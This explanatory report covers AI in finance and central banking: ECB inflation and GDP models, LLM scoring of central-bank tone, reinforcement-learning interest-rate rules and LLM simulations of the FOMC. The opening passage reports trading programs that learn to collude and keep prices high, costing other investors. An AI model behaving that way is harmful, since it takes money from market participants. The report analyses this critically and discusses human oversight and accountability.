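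Learning took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second, even 20 million would take more than three years of American trading days. Newer methods may be faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes work by Frick in which product-pricing programs learned to keep prices high after much shorter training than the method used here needs. Firms can also train trading programs in simulated markets. But programs that rival firms train separately have not learned to respond to one another, so the collusion might not continue once they trade against each other.

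In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement. The objection matters in law, because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent and would find neither here. It matters less to the investors trading against the programs. In the simulation with little random trading, each program earned about 54 and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. Most of that loss came from knowing less than the programs, and the programs' restraint added only about 10.

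Collusion also made prices less accurate, which could in principle raise some companies' cost of capital for longer than a flash crash does. The simulation cannot test this because each asset expires after one round.

### What trading firms use now

Some autonomous AI is already trading, but there is limited evidence of how much. Dou and colleagues report that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, that some digital platforms offer trading bots based on it, and that leading hedge funds are adopting AI. They add that hedge funds often train programs for carrying out orders in simulated markets before using the programs in real ones. Such a program chooses how to buy or sell something that a manager may already have picked, which is a much narrower job than deciding what to own.

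None of these examples gives AI's share of trading, and neither does the 2026 British survey, in which few firms expected AI agents to execute trades.

Trading records alone may not settle whether AI systems act alike in live markets. Two funds that sell in the same minute may have copied each other, used similar models or read the same news. Hansen and Lee give this difficulty as one reason for studying LLMs in a laboratory. A regulator watching live orders also cannot make one firm's program temporarily change its trades to see how the others respond.

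Access to the systems themselves would help more. Before a crisis, a supervisor could give many firms' models the same scenarios, as Ross and colleagues did, and compare their orders. Danielsson and Uthemann propose a similar approach, with a register of the AI that financial firms use for critical functions and direct links through which a regulator's own AI could query the firms' systems about how they would react.

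The simulations also leave out the position limits and kill switches that real firms use. People at each firm set their program's objective and can switch the program off, but they cannot switch off other firms' programs. If many firms do so at once, buyers can disappear, as they did in May 2010.

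## How do central banks use machine learning in forecasts and decisions?

A committee sets a central bank's policy rate and can ignore any program's output. Machine learning influences the committee mainly through forecasts. The European Central Bank, which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, has used a machine-learning model to forecast inflation since the end of 2022. In tests, the model's forecasts were about as accurate as the staff's up to six months ahead and less accurate after that.

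### From data to vote

Interest rates affect prices slowly, so a central bank has to act on the inflation it expects. The table shows the steps in an ECB forecast, from the first data to the decision of the Governing Council, made up of the ECB's six-member Executive Board and the heads of the euro countries' central banks.

| Step | Where machine learning enters | Where people can change the result |
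|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | LLMs help to classify data | Statisticians can correct or exclude data |
| Estimating current growth | An experimental model provides a cross-check on the standard ones | Economists choose the models and their data |
| Forecasting with models | One of the models estimates a range for inflation | Economists decide how much weight to give each model |
| Applying judgement | The same range helps staff assess how far inflation could miss their forecast | Staff adjust the figures for anything the models leave out |
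| Discussing the forecast | Members can use text analysis to check the tone of speeches | Any member can dispute the forecast or the risks |
| Deciding | Nowhere | The Governing Council sets the rates |

Staff judgement matters because a model uses only what is in its data. Suppose a government announces that it will raise sales tax from 20% to 22% next January on goods that make up half of household spending. If shops pass on the whole increase, consumer prices will rise by about 0.8%, but nothing in past prices or wages would lead a model to predict it. Staff can add this rise to the forecast by hand. They can also reject a model's result, as Fed staff did in the early 1990s when a model based on M2 pointed to deflation.

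### How the inflation model produces a range

The ECB's model is a quantile regression forest, which is related to the tree ensembles that lenders use. Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes explain it in *Density forecasts of inflation*, an ECB working paper. The model uses 60 indicators of expected inflation, costs, economic activity and financial conditions. These include measures of the money supply, whose growth central banks no longer target.

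A tree sorts past months into groups by asking questions about the indicators. Suppose one tree asks whether wages are growing faster than 3%, and then whether unusually many firms plan to raise prices. Today the answer to both is yes, as it was in ten past months. In the half-year after each of those months, annualised inflation was as follows (the figures are invented):

1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9 and 3.5%.

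An ordinary tree would forecast the average, 2.3%. A quantile tree keeps all ten results, so it can also show how widely they vary. The ECB reports the range from the 16th to the 84th percentile, here 1.8% to 2.9%, which should contain the outcome about two thirds of the time. The median is 2.15%, and the range extends further above it than below, so staff would say the risks are on the upside.

A single tree depends too much on accidents in the data. The forest therefore has 500 trees. The computer grows each one from a different random sample of past months and lets it choose from only a random third of the indicators at each question. Every group must contain at least ten data points. To combine the trees, the computer gives each past month a weight:

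w = average over all trees of (1/n if the month is in today's group, 0 if it is not),

where n is the number of months in the group. A month that shares a group of ten with today in 100 of the 500 trees gets a weight of 2%. The computer then lines up the past results from lowest to highest and adds up their weights until it reaches 16%, 50% or 84%.

Most of the ECB's other models are linear. If a 10% rise in energy costs adds 0.3 percentage points to inflation in such a model, a 20% rise adds 0.6. But according to an ECB research article, firms may raise prices faster, and by proportionately more, after a large shock than after a small one. A decision tree can account for this by putting months with very large cost increases in a separate group.

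### Where the forest does better and worse

Lenza and colleagues simulated the forecasts the forest would have made since 2002, training it each quarter only on data from earlier months. They compared its central forecast with the published projections of the Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries). The table shows the typical error in percentage points, with large errors weighted more heavily. Core inflation excludes energy and food.

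| Months ahead | Headline: forest | Headline: staff | Core: forest | Core: staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 1.97 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

At 12 months, the forest's errors were about a fifth larger than the staff's on both measures. Unlike the forest, staff could use news about future taxes, government budgets or the war in Ukraine.

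Lenza and colleagues judged the whole range of each forecast with a score that is lower when the forecast puts more probability close to the actual result. A combination of 500 linear models did better than the forest on headline inflation a year ahead, scoring 0.88 against 0.93, but the forest did slightly better on core inflation, at 0.37 against 0.39. The forest also beat a survey of outside forecasters at predicting inflation in the current year, by 0.08 to 0.21 in the fourth quarter. This comparison somewhat favours the forest, because it used revised data that the forecasters did not have at the time. The outside forecasters did better at predicting inflation a year ahead.

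Results varied widely between periods, which the averages don't show. The forest adapted faster than the linear models to the long spell of low inflation before the pandemic. But it overreacted during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, and the linear models were quicker to detect the rebound that followed.

Both struggled when inflation surged after the pandemic. The forest builds its range from past results, so neither end can exceed the highest inflation rate in its data. Euro area inflation passed 10% in 2022, far above any earlier rate in the data, which began in 1991. This ceiling cannot fully explain the difficulty, because linear models do not have it and also struggled. Lenza and colleagues conclude that the forest should complement the other models, not replace them.

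### Estimating current growth

Official figures for a quarter's economic output (GDP) arrive about a month after the quarter ends, so central banks estimate GDP from monthly data such as industrial production and business surveys. *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world* (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025) compares the ECB's standard models with a second quantile regression forest, which it calls experimental.

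The comparison covered the 14 quarters from early 2022 to mid-2025. The random forest made larger errors than the standard models five months before the end of a quarter but smaller ones near its end. It did best in 2022, when the economy was reopening and energy prices were soaring, so machine learning does not always fail in unusual conditions. Shocks are easier to handle when estimating current growth than when forecasting, because data on factory output and sales already reflect them. Over a longer period starting in 2017, the forest was slightly worse than the standard models.

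Staff projections that included judgement were more accurate overall than the standard models. Economists had just rebuilt those models because the old ones had tended to underestimate growth since the pandemic. For the period before the pandemic, however, the old models did better than the rebuilt ones. A central bank that keeps whichever model did best recently may therefore choose one suited to conditions that have passed.

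The standard models' estimate of growth for the third quarter of 2025 stayed between 0.2% and 0.3% for months, then slipped just below 0.2% in mid-October after weak figures for industry and services. The first official figure was close to that, and the forest model's last estimate was slightly too high. One upward revision, in September, came largely from corrections to old industrial data, so the people who compile statistics can change a forecast without changing the model.

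LLMs can add information to forecasts that is hard to put into numbers. In *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper, ECB economists had ChatGPT score the tone of news releases about a monthly business survey. Adding the scores to two standard estimates of current GDP made both significantly more accurate, according to *ChatGPT analysis improves GDP forecasting, ECB study finds*. But tests on old news releases can overstate an LLM's accuracy, because its training text may include what happened next.

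### Scoring the language of central banks

Central banks also move interest rates by talking. If investors expect the policy rate to rise, lenders may charge more for a five-year loan before the committee raises it. Statements that point to higher rates are called hawkish, and those that point to lower rates are called dovish.

The Bundesbank's *Monetary policy communication according to artificial intelligence* (2025) describes MILA, a system that uses Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to rate ECB statements sentence by sentence. MILA first works out where inflation stands relative to the 2% target. It then puts each sentence about the economy into one of five categories, with a short reason, and ordinary software calculates a score:

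score = [hawkish + 0.5 × (moderately hawkish − moderately dovish) − dovish] / all sentences that are not neutral.

A statement with six hawkish, eight moderately hawkish, four moderately dovish and two dovish sentences would score (6 + 2 − 2) / 20 = 0.3, on a scale from −1 to +1.

*Monetary-Intelligent Language Agent (MILA)* (Geiger, Kanelis and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that scores how hawkish or dovish the ECB's press conferences are. It scores them as mostly dovish from 2011 to 2021, with a clear shift in 2022, when the ECB began raising interest rates. The paper reports that the system is accurate and consistent, although this is its developers' own assessment. Readers can check the scores more easily than a forecast, because they can judge for themselves whether a sentence sounds hawkish.

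A statement can score well for tone and still be wrong. In September 2021 the ECB said it expected the rise in inflation to be largely temporary. MILA rates that sentence as moderately dovish and positive, which is a fair reading, but inflation later passed 10%.

Joachim Nagel, the Bundesbank's president, uses AI to check whether his speeches strike the right balance between hawkish and dovish, according to Reuters' *Bundesbank chief uses AI to check dovish-hawkish balance in speeches* (2025). The Bundesbank thinks such a check might have helped in October 2022, when the ECB raised rates by 0.75 percentage points but markets reacted as if it had turned dovish, perhaps because the statement was so gloomy.

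Investment banks run similar tools on the same speeches. If many investors rely on similar models, they may all misread a statement in the same way. The Bundesbank's *Using artificial intelligence to decode the language of central banks* warns that machines could end up communicating with other machines. If a central banker edits a speech until the software scores it well, the software also slightly influences what the public hears.

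### Can a forecast steer the vote?

The Governing Council has formal authority over the ECB's rates, but whoever prepares the forecast can have real authority, meaning effective control over the decision. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, members gain less from preparing their own forecasts as the staff's forecast improves. Suppose most members rely on the staff's forecast and would vote to raise rates if they expected inflation above 2.2%. The staff, who have no vote, would then decide the outcome by settling on a forecast of 2.4% rather than 2.1%.

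How much of this influence comes from machine learning depends on how closely staff follow the model. Lenza and colleagues found that when the forest's forecasts differed from those of the linear models, the staff's forecasts tended to differ in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4. The ECB adopted the forest only at the end of the period studied, so staff were not copying it. Their judgement had probably captured some of the same patterns.

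*Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) reports how the forest performed after its adoption. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the forest's range for core inflation lay mostly or entirely above the official projections, and inflation came out 20 basis points above them. Staff evidently did not just adopt the model's figures, and these two projections would have been more accurate if staff had moved them towards the model's. But two quarters are very few, and some of the model's updates used newer data than the projections did.

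Arce and colleagues also note that such models may reduce the need for expert judgement, especially where experts now adjust forecasts to make up for the limits of standard models. That would save work, but a central bank that stopped training people to make these adjustments would become more dependent on the model. Staff have the better record at forecasting a year ahead, which is a strong reason to keep them.

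Committee members can also judge that the outlook has changed before staff update their forecasts. The ECB's *Economic Bulletin Issue 3, 2026* (2026) reports that on 30 April the Governing Council left rates unchanged, even though it judged that the war in the Middle East had increased the risks of higher inflation and lower growth. Two weeks later, investingLive (2026) quoted an ECB official as saying "we are moving away from the March 2026 baseline". The ECB reports that staff later raised their inflation projections for 2026 and 2027 because of higher energy prices.

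This episode shows that the Council can reassess the risks around a forecast before staff revise it, but it does not show how often committees depart from forecasts. Departures are hard to count because an inflation forecast does not specify a policy rate. Two members can both expect inflation of 2.3% and disagree about whether to act. Counting would be easier if the staff or a model also recommended a rate.

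### Who answers for the forecast?

In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, Mustacchi (2026) argues that the distinction between supporting a decision and making it is less reassuring than it seems, because a system that influences which risks a committee considers can shape its reasoning even if people cast every vote. She wants accountability to start earlier, when staff prepare the analysis. Where AI plays a material part, she says, the central bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone overrode it and who took responsibility for using it. She does not ask for every model to be public.

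In *Old Laws for New Machines*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, Bossone (2026) argues that an institution cannot justify a decision based on an algorithm that cannot justify its output. He adds that current AI models can produce a plausible account of a result afterwards without explaining how they reached it, and that models trained on past data cannot reliably predict new kinds of shock.

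His first objection applies more to MILA than to the inflation forest. The reason MILA gives for a rating is also generated by an LLM, so staff should check the rating against the sentence it rated rather than rely on the reason. For the forest, staff can list the past months behind a forecast and use Shapley values to estimate how much each indicator contributed. Arce and colleagues report that wages and firms' expected selling prices were the main forces behind revisions to the core inflation projections in 2025. These tools show how a forecast was calculated, but someone still has to judge whether the past months are a good guide to the present.

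Central bankers say the tools only inform their decisions. The Bundesbank writes that AI analysis does not replace human expertise, and Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that Nagel thinks the technology should support central banks' mandate, not replace it. Bossone agrees that AI should only inform monetary policy.

The reply is right that people make the final decision, and the ECB's 2025 projections support this. Mustacchi accepts it too, but she asks whether those people can trace and challenge what led to the decision, which the reply does not address. For the second quarter of 2025, the record she proposes would show why staff kept their projection low when the forest model's forecast was higher, and whether the Governing Council heard about the disagreement before it voted.

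## Could a machine set interest rates?

Software can already calculate a policy rate from published data, and a legislature could order its central bank to adopt the result. It is much less clear whether policy would improve. Some researchers have trained programs that beat the Fed's record in simulated economies, and others have built committees of LLMs that predict most of the Fed's decisions. Neither result shows how well a machine would set rates if people knew it was doing so.

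### The case for fixed rules

Economists argued for replacing central bankers' judgment with a rule long before machine learning. Milton Friedman advised the Fed to make the quantity of money grow by a steady 3% a year. In *Monetary Policy Structures* (1984), a talk to members of Congress, he said that a Fed with only this task would be "a modest accounting agency" and that a computer might as well replace it.

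Friedman thought officials would always find reasons to reject the rule because a mechanical job carries no prestige, and that appointing better people would make little difference. By 1984 he wanted to go further and permanently freeze the stock of cash and reserves, much as the code of some digital currencies later limited their supply. In 1995 an interviewer asked him whether it would be better to abolish the Fed and follow a money growth rule. He said yes, but that there was "no chance at all of it happening", according to Reason's *Abolish the Fed*.

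The 1984 talk also contains a good reason not to let a computer follow that one instruction unsupervised. Friedman estimated that new interest-paying accounts had recently cut velocity by about 11%, the kind of shift that led the Fed to abandon its money targets. He adjusted his own inflation forecasts for the change, but a program with a fixed 3% rule would not have adjusted for it.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made a different case for rules in 1977. They argued that even a well-meaning central bank that understands the economy can produce too much inflation if it is free to decide afresh each year. Surprise inflation can briefly raise employment, because workers and firms have already agreed on wages. Suppose a central bank gains 4 points for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected, and loses the square of the inflation rate. Its best choice each year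 is 2% inflation, whatever people expect. Once people expect 2%, the bank gains nothing from surprise and loses 4 points. If a rule held inflation at zero and people believed it, the bank would lose nothing.

| Inflation that people expect | Actual inflation | Central bank's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 2% | +4 |
| 2% | 0% | −8 |
| 2% | 2% | −4 |

If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the central bank does best by breaking it. People can work this out, so they expect 2% inflation. The central bank then does best by delivering 2%, and the country gets the inflation without any extra jobs. If the central bank had been unable to break its promise, its score would have been 0.

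Automation alone does not solve this problem, because a program that picked the highest-scoring inflation rate each year would also pick 2%. The gain comes from a commitment that is hard to reverse, so people who can overrule the program still face some of the temptation. The argument is weaker for a central bank that has earned trust by keeping its promises.

### The Taylor rule

The best-known formula for the policy rate comes from the economist John Taylor, who published it in 1993. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, write it as

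i = r* + π + 0.5(π − π*) + 0.5y.

Here, i is the policy rate, π is inflation and π* is the inflation target. The neutral real rate, r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain, so it is negative in a slump.

With a neutral real rate of 2, inflation of 3, a target of 2 and an output gap of −1, the formula gives

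i = 2 + 3 + 0.5(3 − 2) + 0.5(−1) = 5%.

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Policy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0% |
| Inflation is 4% instead of 3% | 6.5% |
| The neutral real rate is 1% instead of 2% | 4.0% |
| The output gap is +1% instead of −1% | 6.0% |
| The weight on excess inflation is 1.5 instead of 0.5 | 6.0% |

When inflation rises by one percentage point, the policy rate rises by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation. The other rows show how much judgment the formula leaves to people. Nobody can observe the neutral real rate or the output gap, and competent economists could easily disagree about either by a percentage point. Someone also has to choose the weights.

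### Learning a rule by trial and error

Reinforcement learning offers a way to find a rule without writing the formula first. The version that Wang and colleagues built for a Stanford course has these parts:

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| State | Inflation, unemployment, the output gap and the current policy rate |
| Action | Cut the rate by half a point, hold it or raise it by half a point |
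| Reward | A penalty for missing the targets and for changing the rate |
| Simulated economy | Equations fitted to American data from 1955 to 2025, plus random shocks |

Each quarter, the program picks an action, the equations produce the next quarter's inflation and unemployment, and the program receives its reward. It then updates its rating of that action, much as the trading programs in the collusion study did. A run lasts up to 80 quarters, and over many runs the program learns to pick actions that lead to smaller penalties.

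The penalty in each quarter is

(π − 2)² + 0.5(u − 4.5)² + 0.1(Δi)²,

where u is the unemployment rate and Δi is the change in the policy rate. Leaving the last term aside, inflation of 3% with unemployment of 4.5% costs 1 point. Inflation of 2% with unemployment of 5.7% costs 0.72, so the program would accept the extra unemployment to get inflation down. If the weight on unemployment were 1 instead of 0.5, the second outcome would cost 1.44 and the program would prefer the inflation. The designers therefore settle a political question before training starts, and Wang and colleagues concede that their weights are somewhat arbitrary.

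Wang and colleagues compared several learning methods with the Taylor rule. Tabular Q-learning, which simply keeps a table of ratings for 1,512 possible states, had the lowest average penalty, at 11.27 a quarter, compared with 12.44 for a method that uses a neural network and 12.43 for the Taylor rule. Results varied so much between runs that they call its lead over the neural network negligible. The comparison gives no reason to expect a more elaborate program to set better rates, but it is only weak evidence that the simplest one is best.

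A program that never changed the rate scored 12.94, only 4% worse than the Taylor rule. Wang and colleagues suggest that stability may be valuable in this economy. Another possibility is that interest rates have too little effect in it. The Fed has often raised rates when inflation was rising, so equations fitted to past data can make higher rates look less effective than they are.

Hinterlang and Tänzer got more impressive results in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (2021). They used American data from 1987 to 2007 to build two models of the economy, one from linear equations and one from neural networks. The neural networks fitted the data better. Their program observed inflation and the output gap, set the interest rate, and lost points when either variable missed its target. They then replayed the period with the learned rules in place of the Fed's decisions.

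In the neural-network economy, learned linear rules cut the central bank's loss by more than 35%, and nonlinear rules cut it by more than 43%. Unlike the Taylor rule, a nonlinear rule can respond more than proportionately to high inflation. All the learned rules did better than common formulas and the rates the Fed set. But Hinterlang and Tänzer tested the program in the same economy they had trained it in, while the Fed had to act without practice runs.

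Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these methods depend on accurate simulators and can settle on a poor policy without any sign of failure. A central bank could not replace the simulator with the real economy. One of Wang and colleagues' programs was trained on 10,000 runs of up to 20 years each, or up to 200,000 years in total, while the FOMC normally meets only eight times a year. Random experiments with its interest rate would also put people out of work.

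### When people respond to the new policy

Hinterlang and Tänzer assume that their equations stay the same when the policy changes. They acknowledge an objection that the economist Robert Lucas raised in 1976. People base wages, prices and borrowing partly on what they expect the central bank to do, so a new policy can change the relationships the program learned from.

Suppose inflation is 4%, the target is 2%, and past data show that 80% of any excess lasts into the next year. A program relying on those data predicts that inflation will be 3.6% next year if the policy rate stays the same. If each percentage point on the rate takes 0.4 points off inflation, the program raises the rate by 4 points to reach the target. But the 80% figure comes from years when firms expected the central bank to respond slowly. Once they expect a strong response, they may raise prices less, so that only 40%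 of the excess lasts. Inflation would then have been 2.8% without the increase, and the increase pushes it down to 1.2%, slowing the economy far more than necessary.

To see how much this matters, Hinterlang and Tänzer tried their learned linear rules in 11 other economic models of a kind that can include people's expectations about policy. Inflation and output were generally more stable than under the common formulas. This is encouraging for the linear rules, but they did not run this test on the nonlinear rules, which produced the 43% improvement.

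Even a simple published rule can unexpectedly leave an economy stuck with falling prices. In the long run, the policy rate should equal the neutral real rate plus inflation. With a neutral real rate of 2% and no output gap, the Taylor rule meets this condition when inflation is 2% and the policy rate is 4%. At inflation of −2%, the rule gives a policy rate of −2%, but people would rather hold cash than accept a rate much below zero. If the policy rate stops at zero, it again equals the neutral rate plus inflation, so prices can keep falling.

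Economists disagree about when people's expectations would lead an economy into such a trap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (Chen, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) simulated a household that learned by reinforcement under a rule with two such resting points. The household could settle into outcomes that an older model of learning had ruled out. So a rule that looks safe under one theory of how people learn may be unsafe under another.

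### A committee of LLMs

A machine could also imitate the people who set rates now, instead of learning from a simulated economy. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to play all 12 voting members of the FOMC. Each simulated member gets a real member's biography and the economic figures available at the time.

Each member of the committee first recommends a rate and says how confident they are. The members discuss the economy and then rates, and may change their minds after each statement. The chair proposes a rate and the members vote. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

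Kazinnik and Sinclair ran this procedure for 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. The simulated rate differed from the real one by 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on average, and was within 25 basis points of it at 94% of meetings. The next table compares the procedure with other methods. "Direction" means correctly predicting whether the Fed would raise, cut or hold.

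| Method | Average error, all meetings | Correct direction, all meetings | Average error, 74 meetings with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM committee | 8.3 | 91% | 12.8 |
| Same LLM opinions, combined by a voting formula | 7.5 | 93% | 13.6 |
| Random walk (always predict no change) | 12.6 | 66% | 37.0 |
| Simple Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28% | 35.0 |

The random walk, which predicts no change, did fairly well overall because the Fed left the rate alone at 144 of the meetings. The 74 changes were harder to predict, and on those the LLM committee's average error was about a third of the random walk's. Discussion contributed little to this accuracy, since a formula that combined the same opinions did about as well. It mainly helped the simulated members agree. Without the opening round on the economy, for example, dissent rose by roughly 40%.

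Other simulations have had similar success on smaller samples. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) correctly predicted 15 of 16 decisions in 2023 and 2024, but its LLMs were also given the odds implied by financial markets, so they could partly copy investors' forecasts. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs for Monetary Policy Decision* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) reports that debate between LLMs did improve predictions over standard LLM methods. Debate may help more in some designs than in others.

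Kazinnik and Sinclair also reset their committee to the real policy rate before every meeting and gave it the Fed's real previous statement, so an error at one meeting never carried over to the next. A machine that really set rates would have to start from the results of its own earlier decisions. Holm-Hadulla (2026), in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, notes that accuracy was "much lower" when an earlier version was tested unconditionally, without the resets. The July paper does not report such a test.

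### Memory and emergencies

GPT-4o's training data covered most of these meetings. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it to recall the decisions, without giving it any economic data, it could state the rate change for 97% of them. They therefore compared the simulation's errors before and after October 2023, when the model's training data end. The average error was 8.2 basis points for the 196 earlier meetings and 9.1 for the 22 later ones. Nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcomes the model could recall, which suggests it was not simply copying from memory.

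This is good evidence against simple copying, but the later sample is small. The committee got the direction right at only 78% of the 23 most recent meetings, compared with 91% overall. Forecasts that Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded in April 2026 were for a cut that month and an increase in June, but the Fed held rates both times. A corrected version of the software gets both decisions right, but only in hindsight.

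The simulation's largest errors came when the Fed acted most forcefully. At its emergency meeting on 15 March 2020, early in the pandemic, the Fed cut its rate by one percentage point, while the simulated committee cut it by about a third of a point. At each of four meetings in 2022, the Fed raised the rate by 0.75 points, and the simulation raised it by only 0.23 to 0.38 points. The paper describes the simulated increases as half-point steps, but its list of predicted rates implies the smaller figures.

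Although the simulation's decisions were sometimes too cautious, in October 2008, during the financial crisis, it cut the rate further than the Fed did, to 0.5% rather than 1%. The simulation's average error of 8.3 basis points is therefore a poor guide to how such a committee would perform in a crisis, when a wrong decision does the most damage.

### Pressure and new members

Kazinnik and Sinclair next used their committee to study political pressure. In a simulation of the July 2026 meeting, the president demanded a rate of 2.625%, one percentage point below the current one. When only the chair gave in and proposed that rate, the other members voted it down. The final rate was 3.80%, compared with 3.81% without pressure.

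A public campaign, in which every member knew about the demand, worked better. It lowered the final rate by about 10 basis points, even though the message contained no economic news. A public demand for a one-point increase raised the rate by about the same amount. The experiment covered only one meeting, but if the campaign had the same effect at eight meetings in a row, the rate would be about 0.8 points lower.

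Kazinnik and Sinclair see a parallel in President Nixon's pressure on Arthur Burns, the Fed's chairman, before the 1972 election. The Fed did ease policy, but much of its committee already shared Burns's outlook, so he did not have to force it to lower rates. The parallel is suggestive, but a real committee might respond less or more than the LLMs did, because LLMs tend to react to whatever their instructions mention. The experiment is better evidence about LLMs than about real committees. If a central bank let LLMs set rates and read the news, a president could influence them just by speaking publicly.

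Changing the members had a much larger effect. In a hypothetical period of rising unemployment and persistent inflation, Kazinnik and Sinclair replaced four of the 12 members with well-known hawks or doves from the Fed's past.

| Committee | Policy rate after four meetings |
|---|---|
| Four hawks added | 4.06% |
| Actual members | 2.96% |
| Four doves added | 2.38% |

The gap of 168 basis points is much larger than the effect of changing the chair (about 2 basis points) or of telling the committee to care only about inflation (about 6). The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the gap builds up over four meetings and involves four people, while the other two figures are averages for a single meeting. At the first meeting, the added hawks and doves preferred rates that were 37 basis points apart. Even so, whoever wrote the members' descriptions would have a lot of real authority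 over an LLM committee.

### Predicting a committee is not choosing good policy

The 218-meeting test scores the simulation on how closely it matches the Fed's decisions, including any mistakes the Fed made. In January 2022 the Fed kept its rate near zero while the simulated committee raised it to 0.42%, which counts as one of the simulation's 12 worst errors. But the Fed began raising rates at its next meeting and later made several increases of 75 basis points, so raising them earlier might well have been better policy.

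The Taylor rule's poor score likewise shows that the rule was a bad guide to what the Fed would do next, not whether the economy would have fared better under it. To find that out, we would need to know what inflation and unemployment would have been at a different interest rate. Unlike the LLM studies, Hinterlang and Tänzer try to estimate this, but their estimate is only as reliable as their simulated economy.

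A simulated committee also depends on a real one. Kazinnik and Sinclair base their simulated members on the real members' careers, and add the members' recent speeches when simulating current meetings. If LLMs replaced the committee, there would be no new speeches or decisions from human members to draw on. The system would then have to respond to new kinds of shock using the opinions of people who had left office years earlier.

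### Should a central bank hand over the decision?

The best argument for letting a machine set interest rates is consistency. The Taylor rule produces the same rate from the same figures whoever is in office, so firms can plan around it. Following a rule also addresses Friedman's complaint about officials, who have careers and prestige to protect. An LLM committee is much less attractive on these grounds, because its decisions change with how its members are described and with political news.

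Even with a formula, people can apply political pressure to the inputs. In the Taylor example, lowering the estimate of the neutral real rate from 2% to 1% cuts the policy rate by one percentage point, as much as the president demanded in the experiment. Few voters would notice a dispute over the estimate of a rate that nobody can observe. A public vote by named officials may be harder to influence quietly.

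The objective is also in dispute. American law requires the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices but does not specify how much unemployment is worth accepting to reduce inflation by one point. A program would need a number for that trade-off, which a committee can leave open and argue about case by case. Congress could set the number, which would make the choice more democratic than it is now, but it would have to agree on a trade-off that politicians usually prefer not to state.

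Rare crises are harder still, because there are too few of them to train on, and Hinterlang and Tänzer's data end in 2007, just before the financial crisis. The policy rate is only part of the response. As Holm-Hadulla points out, central banks also decide what to tell the public and whether to buy assets, and the LLM simulation covers neither. If a program controlled only the rate, people would still have to make those other decisions, and they would want to coordinate them with the rate.

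Officials could keep the power to overrule the program in an emergency, but this brings back Kydland and Prescott's problem. Firms have little reason to expect the rule to be followed if officials can overrule the program whenever they like. Without any such power, though, nobody could correct a mistake like the one in the March 2020 simulation. A compromise would let the committee depart from the rule only after a public vote with published reasons. That would preserve some of the commitment, and the program would still be making only a delegated decision. The compromise would not help much if committee members came to approve the program's rate without checking it.

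Letting a machine set interest rates also raises the question of who has the right to decide. Friedman thought it intolerable that unelected officials could cause a major inflation or recession, and he wanted either a simple automatic rule or more control by elected politicians. His objection applies at least as strongly to the people who design a neural network and choose its reward. A voter can check the arithmetic of a 3% rule or the Taylor rule. Members of Congress can question a Fed chair and hear the reasons for a decision, but nobody could give them comparable reasons for a decision produced by thousands of learned weights.

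On present evidence, these difficulties outweigh the benefits of delegation. Wang and colleagues conclude that current methods are not ready to guide policy directly but could support policymakers. A central bank could, for instance, publish a program's recommended rate before each meeting and explain any decision to depart from it. After ten years, outsiders could see how the program had performed on new data and perhaps in a crisis. They still would not know how people behave when the program sets rates, because firms and households would have been responding to the committee's rate.

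## What happened when computer code issued the money?

Committees still set policy rates, but computer code already sets the supply of some cryptocurrencies. A cryptocurrency is a digital token, and many computers jointly keep a record, called a blockchain, of who owns how much of it. The code mostly follows fixed rules and is not AI, so these currencies are good evidence of what happens when an algorithm sets the money supply, but not of how well an AI system would manage it.

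Bitcoin's code has limited the number of coins as planned since 2009, but the price has swung wildly. TerraUSD, which had a rule for keeping its price at one dollar, collapsed within a week in May 2022 despite a defence that cost billions.

### Why there will be about 21 million Bitcoins

Operators called miners compete to add batches of transactions, or blocks, to Bitcoin's blockchain. The winner of each round receives newly created coins. The reward started at 50 coins and halves every 210,000 blocks. The software regularly adjusts the difficulty of the competition so that each block takes about ten minutes, which means the reward halves roughly every four years.

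| Period | New coins per block | Coins created | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | 50 | 10,500,000 | 10,500,000 |
| 2012–2016 | 25 | 5,250,000 | 15,750,000 |
| 2016–2020 | 12.5 | 2,625,000 | 18,375,000 |
| 2020–2024 | 6.25 | 1,312,500 | 19,687,500 |
| 2024–about 2028 | 3.125 | 656,250 | 20,343,750 |

Each period adds half as many coins as the one before, so the total approaches

210,000 × 50 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 210,000 × 50 × 2 = 21 million.

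About 20.1 million coins exist now. The reward will round down to zero around 2140, slightly short of the full 21 million.

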